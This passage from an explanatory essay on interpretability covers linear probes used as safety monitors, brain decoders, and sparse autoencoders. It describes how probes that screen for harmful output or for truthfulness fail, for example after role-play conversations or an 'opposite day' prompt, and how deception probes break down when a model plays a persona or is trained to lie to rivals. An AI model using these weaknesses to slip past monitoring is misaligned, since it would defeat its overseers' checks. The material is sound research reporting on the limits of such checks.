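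In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed this into a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its linear probe takes activations from the model as the model writes, so it can flag an unfinished answer. This makes training difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to dangerous instructions and the other to ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the probe towards predicting a 50 percent chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Anthropic's training method instead averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gives the most weight to the places where its scores for harm are highest. The probe then incurs little penalty for scoring the opening as harmless.

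When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe's score and 45 percent on the second classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

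Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system processes live traffic without acting on its results. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Anthropic's first classifier system had refused 0.38 percent. These figures suggest that the system would disturb few users, but they don't measure how many harmful requests it missed.

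Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a larger model, would add roughly 1 percent to the computation. The first system added 23.7 percent. Most of the new system's added computation comes from the second classifier. A probe that takes 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

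The probe works on every copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was fitted to that model's activations. For their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Sonnet 4's own activations.

### Brain decoders need fitting to each person

Neuroscientists have built decoders for the human brain that are similar to probes, but they can't simply copy one from person to person. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes a decoder from Alexander Huth's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers fitted a separate decoder to each person's scans.

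The decoders usually produced the gist rather than the exact words when given scans of the same people hearing new stories. When one participant heard a speaker say they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the output was about a woman who had not started learning to drive. A decoder trained on one person could not decode another person's scans.

Differences in the shape of people's brains could cause some of this failure, but Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, note that differences in the fine pattern of activity remain after anatomical alignment. For all 20 ordered pairs among five people, they trained a converter that turned one person's visual activity into a form that the other person's decoder could use. The decoder could then reconstruct pictures the first person had seen, with only slightly lower accuracy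 than a decoder trained on that person. The two people didn't need to have seen the same training pictures.

Jerry Tang and Huth used a similar approach for language in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024). They treated each of three people in turn as the new person and the other two as references. They trained the reference decoders on 10 hours of stories, then used scans of all three people during the same shorter recordings to fit a linear conversion from the new person's activity to the references' activity. With 70 minutes of stories for this alignment, the reference decoders performed 9.2 standard deviations above chance on a new story. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own scans reached 15.3.

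Aligning the brains with 70 minutes of silent films instead gave 8.3, even though the decoder still had to recover words from a spoken story. This suggests that some of the brain activity represents meaning in the same way for stories and films. Using films could also help people with aphasia, a language disorder, who may have trouble following the stories normally used for training.

Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* covers the journal version of this work, published in February 2025. The university's announcement, *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), describes the improvement as a cut in training from 16 hours to one. By comparison, a probe needs no alignment data to work on a second copy of Gemini, and it loses no accuracy apart from the effects of rounding.

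Scans of other people's brains can provide a good starting point when there is little data from a new person, but they don't replace scans of that person. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used scans of four people to predict how each part of a new person's brain would respond to stories. Models transferred from the other participants were more accurate than models trained only on the same small amount of data from the new person, and adding more reference participants improved them further. But *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which had 13.5 hours of scans from each of eight people, found that collecting more data from one person helped decoding more than collecting data from several.

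Like the seed experiments, these experiments show that representations are similar enough for a fairly simple conversion to recover much of the information, but someone has to measure the new brain or network to find the conversion. The comparison is only approximate, though, because fMRI averages the activity of many thousands of neurons. The scans show that broad patterns differ between people, but not which individual neurons store a concept in each person.

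### Clones share a genome, not a brain

A shared genome corresponds to shared training code, not shared weights, so identical twins and cloned animals are not equivalent to identical copies of an AI model.

Some of the chance differences in wiring between genetically identical flies affect their behaviour. Linneweber and colleagues reported in 2020 that flies tended to walk straighter towards an object when the wiring of a visual circuit differed more between its left and right sides. This unevenness was not inherited. When the researchers increased it, the flies followed objects better.

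The Amazon molly is an all-female fish that reproduces by cloning itself. In a 2017 study, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf separated newborn mollies and raised them alone in nearly identical tanks. Despite having the same genes and almost the same surroundings, the fish developed consistent individual differences in behaviour. Giving other mollies more time with companions didn't increase the variation. Tiny differences between the tanks could have contributed to the differences in behaviour, and the study didn't examine where the fish stored any particular concept.

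Copying a weight file is closer to duplicating an adult brain with every connection and its strength intact, which biological reproduction never does.

### When copies stop being identical

Even copies with the same weights can produce slightly different activations. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Standard double-precision arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of requests at once, may add in different orders. Language models usually keep fewer digits than double precision does, so their rounding errors are larger, but these errors are normally still small compared with the signal a probe detects.

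Rounding changes a probe's classification only when the score is very close to the threshold. It can also change the model's next word, after which two copies may write quite different answers. The same probe still applies to both because their weights are identical. Storing the weights with fewer digits alters the model more than this rounding does. A long conversation can also change how a concept appears in the activations, even when the weights stay the same.

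Customer-specific fine-tuning does change the computation. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both let customers train some of the companies' models further on the customers' own examples. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter, for each customer. For the same text, the activations then match the original model's up to the first layer that the adapter changes, and may differ from there on. A probe on an earlier layer would work exactly as before, but a probe on a later layer would need new tests.

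Developers can also use this partial sharing. To build a classifier that needs less compute, Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a copy of Claude to detect dangerous prompts and shared the earlier layers with the main model. This classifier slightly outperformed a separate one a quarter of the main model's size. The main model's weights, and therefore its activations, did not change.

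A system can appear to learn about its user without changing any weights. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, gives the model information from earlier conversations as additional text. Other products update their weights but keep all copies identical. In 2025, the company behind the programming tool Cursor said it trained its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted suggestions, and released new versions frequently throughout the day. All users shared one model, so the developer could refit one probe for each release.

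Researchers have also been testing models whose copies could diverge with use. Google's Titans design, published around the start of 2025, includes a memory module whose weights change while the model processes text. SEAL, a method from researchers at MIT later that year, has a language model write its own training examples and then fine-tune itself on them. If a company gave each customer a copy that kept learning, the copies would start with the same weights, but their weights would gradually diverge. A single fixed probe would then have to work on every copy and keep working as the copies learned, as an inborn circuit does. The company could still inspect each copy and refit its probe, but the work would grow with the number of copies.

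Models from different laboratories, such as Gemini and Claude, come from separate training runs and aren't copies of each other. They may not even have the same number of activations in a layer, in which case a probe for one would have the wrong number of inputs for the other. Converting a probe from one model to the other would require activations from both, and companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text output. Anthropic can put one probe on every copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can't inspect Gemini's activations without Google's cooperation.

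## A conversation that reverses a model's factuality signal

Identical copies of a model can be in very different states because their activations depend on all the preceding text in the conversation. A probe that works on every copy when each is given the same short question might fail on one of them after a long discussion about mysticism.

In experiments at Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a few exchanges were sometimes enough to make a probe for factual answers rank false answers above true ones (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*).

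### Scoring true and false answers

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google with 27 billion weights. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed just by detecting one of the words. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

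For each question, the researchers inserted both "yes" and "no" as the model's answer and recorded the activations while the model processed that word. This let them score the true and false answers regardless of which the model would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on 90 percent of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. They chose a layer by checking how well the probe classified answers to the held-out generic questions, including within the conversations they were about to study, which gave the probe a good chance of staying accurate there.

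They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a higher score means "more factual". The factual answer is a⁺, the other answer is a⁻, and the sum covers every question in the set. Suppose there are two questions. At the start of a conversation, the true answers score 2 and 1 and the false answers both score −1, so the margin is 3 + 2 = 5. Later the true answers score −1 and 0 and the false answers score 2 and 1, so the margin is −3 − 1 = −4, and the probe scores the false answer higher on both questions. Lowering all four original scores by 3 would have left the margin at 5.

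### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant agrees, then gives false answers to two example questions, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this prompt, a probe trained without any earlier conversation cleanly separated true answers from false ones. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A similar probe for ethical answers reversed too, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

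The signal may reverse because a probe trained on ordinary questions detects the answer that the situation calls for. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so that answer is normally the true one, but on opposite day it is false. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were true. They used this more robust probe for the main tests that followed.

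### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the replies. In one, from earlier research, a user talks to a model about whether it is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Throughout both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic facts, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's own topic.

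The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
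| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on treating a denial of qualia as the factual answer, which is debatable. The chakras questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal there was at least as clear. The chakras conversation also had an effect outside its own topic, making Gemma noticeably worse at questions about what it is.

The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies instead of replaying someone else's. The effect appeared at nearly every layer from about a third of the way through the model onward, where the probe first became reliable. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent from the 4-billion-weight version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of earlier text.

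The signal could also switch back quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Another test added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user says the model has been under evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakras margin much of the way back, but not above zero. It also unexpectedly reduced the margin for generic facts, though Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

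Unusual content alone had less effect. The margin barely changed after Gemma received a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as one the user had asked for. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted the margin more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The last experiment tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether the answer should be "yes". Adding it with no earlier text made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". Adding it after the chakras conversation made "yes" less likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. This direction came from a different point in the text than the factuality direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality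 direction causes Gemma's answers.

### A moved concept or a wrong label

Gemma may represent truth along a different direction after the conversation, which would make the probe out of date. Alternatively, the probe may always have measured what the character Gemma is playing would sincerely claim, rather than truth. An ordinary assistant sincerely claims true things, so the two match at the start of a conversation, and a researcher could easily mislabel the direction. Under this second explanation, the direction would have kept its meaning when the conversation turned to chakras, and only the character would have changed.

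Training on opposite-day examples would not rule this out. Someone playing the game still knows the truth while saying the reverse, so the examples separate truth from what the model says but not from what its character believes.

Lampinen and colleagues also think role play explains the results better than a change in the model's underlying knowledge does. The rapid switching during the argument and the weak effect of stories support this view. Other research has found that models drift away from their usual assistant character in long conversations. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Lu and colleagues identified a direction in activation space along which this drift happens, particularly when the model is reflecting on itself or the user is vulnerable.

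Directions for characters can also help detect deception. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small language models (8 billion weights or fewer) play honest characters, such as a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They trained deception probes on three numbers summarising where an answer fell among these characters. These probes usually worked better on unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on all the activations, although some did worse on the kind of data they were trained on.

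However, playing a character doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model identified itself as the character every time, but its truth representation changed little. Claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, scored slightly higher than other false claims but remained mostly on the false side. The main tests presented each claim as the user's words, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. This doesn't seem to explain the difference, because placing the claims in the model's turn didn't change the results much. A prompt that names a character may have less effect than a conversation in which the model has already spoken as that character for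 several turns.

Checking whether a better probe can still find the truth can distinguish a wrong label from a loss of information. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tried this with a game where the model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true number and the required answer are always opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on allies could be measuring either.

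Jayabahu measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random case with a true 1 above a random case with a true 0. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals. It ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true number could still be read from them.

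The game is an easy case because the prompt states the secret number, so the probe might only be detecting a stored copy. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both roles could still decode the number, but only from deeper layers.

A related experiment shows how the choice of probe can make a model seem to change. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts (background instructions that come before the conversation) and left the weights alone. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified every ally case correctly, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Most of the apparent effect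 of the prompts therefore came from refitting the probes on data in which truth and the required answer could not be told apart.

Concepts can still move between contexts. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated numbers to the queue task, the AUC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured movement more directly by comparing the direction from false to true for individual statements with and without relevant background text. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers, much closer in middle layers, and never identical. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than text that agreed with it. A wrong label probably explains much of the reversal in Gemma, but some real movement may contribute.

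### Training probes on more varied conversations

Training a probe on many kinds of conversation might produce one that tracks only truth. Including opposite day in the training was a small step in this direction, but it wasn't enough.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance in two situations, with AUCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user had asked the model to act as a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the request. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one of them. This is somewhat encouraging because it shows that a general direction exists for those cases, but the test doesn't show how the probe would do in a situation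 missing from its training.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to testing that. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They then put true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal which was which. Many earlier probes did badly, and other tests helped to explain why. In one, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful.

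Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with extra questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, as on opposite day. On Gemma 3 27B, this probe averaged an AUC of 0.900 across the characters, compared with 0.668 for a similar probe trained without those questions. It also scored 0.999 when the prompt described a character who privately believed a false sum but didn't require the model to repeat it. This is evidence against the idea that such training can never separate truth from a character's beliefs. But the probe scored only 0.693 for the wizard, possibly because the model has learned so much about that fictional world. The researchers tested single questions, so it is unclear whether their probe would still work in the chakras conversation.

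For now, varied training only partly solves the problem, because it can remove confusions that researchers have anticipated, but a probe can still fail on others. The problem may be less severe for the deployed probes described earlier, which look for dangerous requests instead of truth, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't test those.

### Changes of state in a person

A person's brain can also respond differently without much change to its wiring. *Dynamical networks* describes how neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust neurons' activity, can strengthen or weaken the effect of connections while the physical network stays the same.

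Attention changes how the brain represents concepts too. In *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017) scanned 12 people as they watched short clips of animals. In some runs the participants watched for repeated kinds of animal, and in others for repeated behaviours, such as eating or running. With the same clips, attending to behaviour made the brain's responses to different behaviours easier to tell apart, and attending to the kind of animal did the same for different kinds of animal. In *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, Zhang and Gallant (2026) found that the cortex represented vehicles and traffic signs more strongly in people driving through a virtual city than in people watching films. This comparison is weaker because the two groups were different people.

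These studies found changes in emphasis, not a reversal like Gemma's. People also remember a conversation, so it leaves lasting changes in their brains, whereas Gemma's weights stay the same and a new conversation starts afresh. Engineers can also reproduce a probe's failure by giving the same text to a second copy of Gemma, which nobody can do with a second person.

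## Finding truthfulness and sentiment in trained language models

Researchers could build the probes that failed in Gemma's chakras conversation only because they could examine Gemma after training. Nothing comparable is possible for a genome, which is fixed before the brain develops. How useful such examination is depends on what developers find when they look for a concept in a trained model, and on whether two searches for the same concept give the same result.

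### From labelled examples to a direction

To find sentiment, an engineer starts with labelled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The engineer runs the model on each review and saves one layer's activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. Each review is now a labelled point in activation space.

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one group's average from the other's:

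Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation for positive reviews, and μ₀ is the average for negative ones. The difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, and does not depend on how widely each group is spread.

A fitted classifier takes the spread into account. One classifier with an exact formula is the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies, and how much each pair varies together, among reviews with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse puts less weight on activations that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Logistic regression estimates the same direction when the activations for both labels have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance.

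Suppose a layer has only two activations. Positive reviews average (4, 1) and negative reviews average (0, 0). Within each group, the first activation has a standard deviation of 4, perhaps because it also depends on the length of the review. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two vary independently. The difference of means is (4, 1), which points mostly along the first activation. The variances are 16 and 0.25, so the Fisher discriminant is (4/16, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4), which points almost entirely along the second. If the activations follow bell curves, the discriminant has an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means.

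The difference of means may work better than the discriminant for steering. To make a negative review's activations resemble those of a positive one, the engineer has to change the first activation much more than the second. A push along the discriminant moves the activations only 30 percent as far along the difference of means as an equally long push in that direction. If the model's later layers respond to movement along the difference of means, the discriminant will have a weaker steering effect, even though it detects sentiment better.

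### Detecting and steering in three models

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a whole family of directions:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every activation. When λ is small, the direction takes nearly full account of the spread. When λ is very large, differences in spread have little effect and the direction approaches the difference of means. In the two-activation example, setting λ to the average variance, 8.125, gives a direction of about (0.81, 0.58), between the two extremes. Researchers also need some λ for real models because a layer has thousands of activations, usually more than they have examples, so Σ has no inverse.

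The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, from three companies. For truthfulness, the researchers used 817 questions with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They calculated the directions from half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

For truthfulness, they measured how much steering along a direction raised the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from words like "terrible" to words like "great". Stronger steering changes more of the model's behaviour, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

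In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best with λ near the average variance, where the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98. With the difference of means, the AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, much closer to the difference of means.

The table shows how strongly each model responded to steering along the direction at the average variance, which was the best probe or close to it in the main test. An effect of 100 percent would equal the effect of steering along the difference of means. The probe and the steering used somewhat different texts in the main test, so the researchers also ran a version with matching texts.

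| Concept | Model | Best AUC, main test | Steering effect, main test | Steering effect, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

Gemma's figure of 130 percent is mostly due to a weak comparison. The matching texts left out an instruction, and without it the difference of means had only a third of its earlier effect. Even there, the best steering directions lay further towards the difference of means than the best probes did.

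The researchers then repeated the main test at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further towards the difference of means than the best probes did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means didn't steer truthfulness at all.

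The difference between detecting a concept and steering with it is clearest in Gemma. Its difference-of-means direction barely detected truthfulness (AUC 0.60) or sentiment (AUC 0.63), but adding it still changed the model's preferences. An engineer looking for a detector would have discarded a direction that works for steering.

These results cover a few concepts in mid-sized models, and the truthfulness directions were tested on questions from the same collection used to find them. The steering scores also measure the model's preferences, which can shift without changing its answer. Still, the split between probing and steering held across nearly every layer and with matching texts, so a developer can't assume that a good probe is also a good way to change a model.

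### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes between the three models. For each pair, they ran the same 12,800 ordinary texts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. The texts had no labels for truthfulness or sentiment.

Suppose w is the list of multipliers in model A's probe. If a matrix M approximately converts B's activations into A's, the equivalent probe for B is Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. In the earlier "tree" example, the map from network B to network A is a quarter turn, and the formula turns A's probe, (1, 0), into (0, 1), the right probe for B.

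In all twelve cases (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts), the transferred probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance (AUC minus 0.5) of the receiving model's own probe. For instance, if the model's own probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40 out of 0.46, or 87 percent. This measure is rather generous because the AUC can't go above 1, which compresses differences near the top. When performance is measured by the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent.

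Steering directions transferred less reliably than probes. After transfer, the difference of means kept between 44 and 93 percent of its effect. This was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases, or in 9 on the stricter measure. Some of this loss may come from the map, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than ordinary text.

These models differ in much more than their random seeds, but a map fitted without concept labels could still transfer a detector from one to another. When the researchers restricted the map to a rotation, with an adjustment for the different numbers of activations, the probes did about as well in 10 of the 12 cases. This fits the earlier finding that networks from different seeds differ by something like a rotation. Being able to transfer detectors also means that much of the labelling may need doing only once, although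 the researchers did use labelled data from the receiving model to choose which member of the family to transfer.

### Looking for features without labels

Sparse autoencoders, the tools that McCann moved between versions of Pythia, can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which probes cannot. An encoder turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each nonzero number by a direction and adding up the products. Each entry in the list is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. Some researchers hoped this method would eventually produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

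An autoencoder has its own weights and its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. An algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another to make the overall match as close as possible, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

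An autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them with an autoencoder trained from a different random seed. A smaller autoencoder trained on Pythia-160m shared 42 percent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Only the autoencoder's seed changed in these experiments, while Llama's weights and activations were identical in every run. The result shows that the same activations can be divided into features in more than one workable way. It is not evidence that Llama stores concepts in different places. The unmatched features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder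 gives a useful decomposition of a model's activations, rather than a definitive list of the features the model uses.

Later work suggests that the disagreement matters less than the raw percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs, though their rule for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Most of the autoencoders' ability to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones more often responded to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

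The unstable features also occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, much as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. The region may therefore be a more reliable guide to where a concept is than any single feature within it.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method significantly improves agreement between autoencoders across seeds on Gemma 2 2B. It also attributes the apparent stability of a rival method to starting all the autoencoders from the same values. Agreement between two runs is good evidence about the model only if the runs started independently.

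### Comparing autoencoders with random directions

Autoencoder features may not correspond to anything in the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

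With a real language model, nobody knows the true features. The researchers therefore trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values and compared them with ordinary ones. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature.

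The table gives results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most relevant feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
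| Random decoder, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best random version came close to the trained autoencoder on concept detection, and another matched it on editing. The researchers also tested how well short descriptions predict a feature's activity, and they report 0.87 for a random version and 0.90 for the trained one. But no random version in the table matched the trained autoencoder on everything, and the one with a fixed random decoder was clearly worse at editing.

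The version that kept its directions near their random start is also less random than it sounds, because it still had considerable room to learn. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A purely random direction in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with one. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered concept detection only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, but even this limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a real feature.

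Part of the problem is that the benchmarks are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard tests repeatedly on the same autoencoder. For this kind of concept detection, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps, but a near tie on such a noisy test is still weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good. On two other standard benchmarks, an autoencoder's scores sometimes got worse the longer it trained.

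Automatic descriptions have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often score about as well on untrained language models with random weights as on trained ones. A feature can therefore have a convincing description without being a concept the model has learned.

Testing what features do separates trained autoencoders from random ones more clearly. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature's contribution from an image model and recorded how the output changed. Li then restored it, removed the contribution of the matching feature in an autoencoder with a different seed, and compared the two changes. They were similar for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, but for none when the second autoencoder had random directions. So,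 at least in image models, autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn features whose effects are more alike than chance would explain.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of autoencoders. That seems right, because the experiments show that a good benchmark score doesn't establish that a feature is real, but they don't show that trained features are arbitrary.

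### Labels and the lack of a unique address

Developers who use an autoencoder to find a particular concept still need labels. To pick the feature for sentiment, for example, researchers compare how active each feature is on positive and negative examples. Somebody has to recognise the concept in those examples, or at least have an answer key. Labelling is easy for the sentiment of a review and harder for a concept that people define differently or can't reliably judge.

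Labels can also capture something other than the concept a researcher has in mind. Sadeghi and Becker looked for a third concept, "unknown", using 4,000 factual questions. They had each model answer every question six times and labelled the question "unknown" if none of the answers was correct. For most questions with this label, the model had declined to answer. The resulting direction therefore mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly, which is not quite the same as separating them by whether the model knows the answer.

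The direction was still useful. Adding it made the models say "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often in place of wrong answers they were unsure of, but only 2 to 5 points more often in place of wrong answers they gave consistently.

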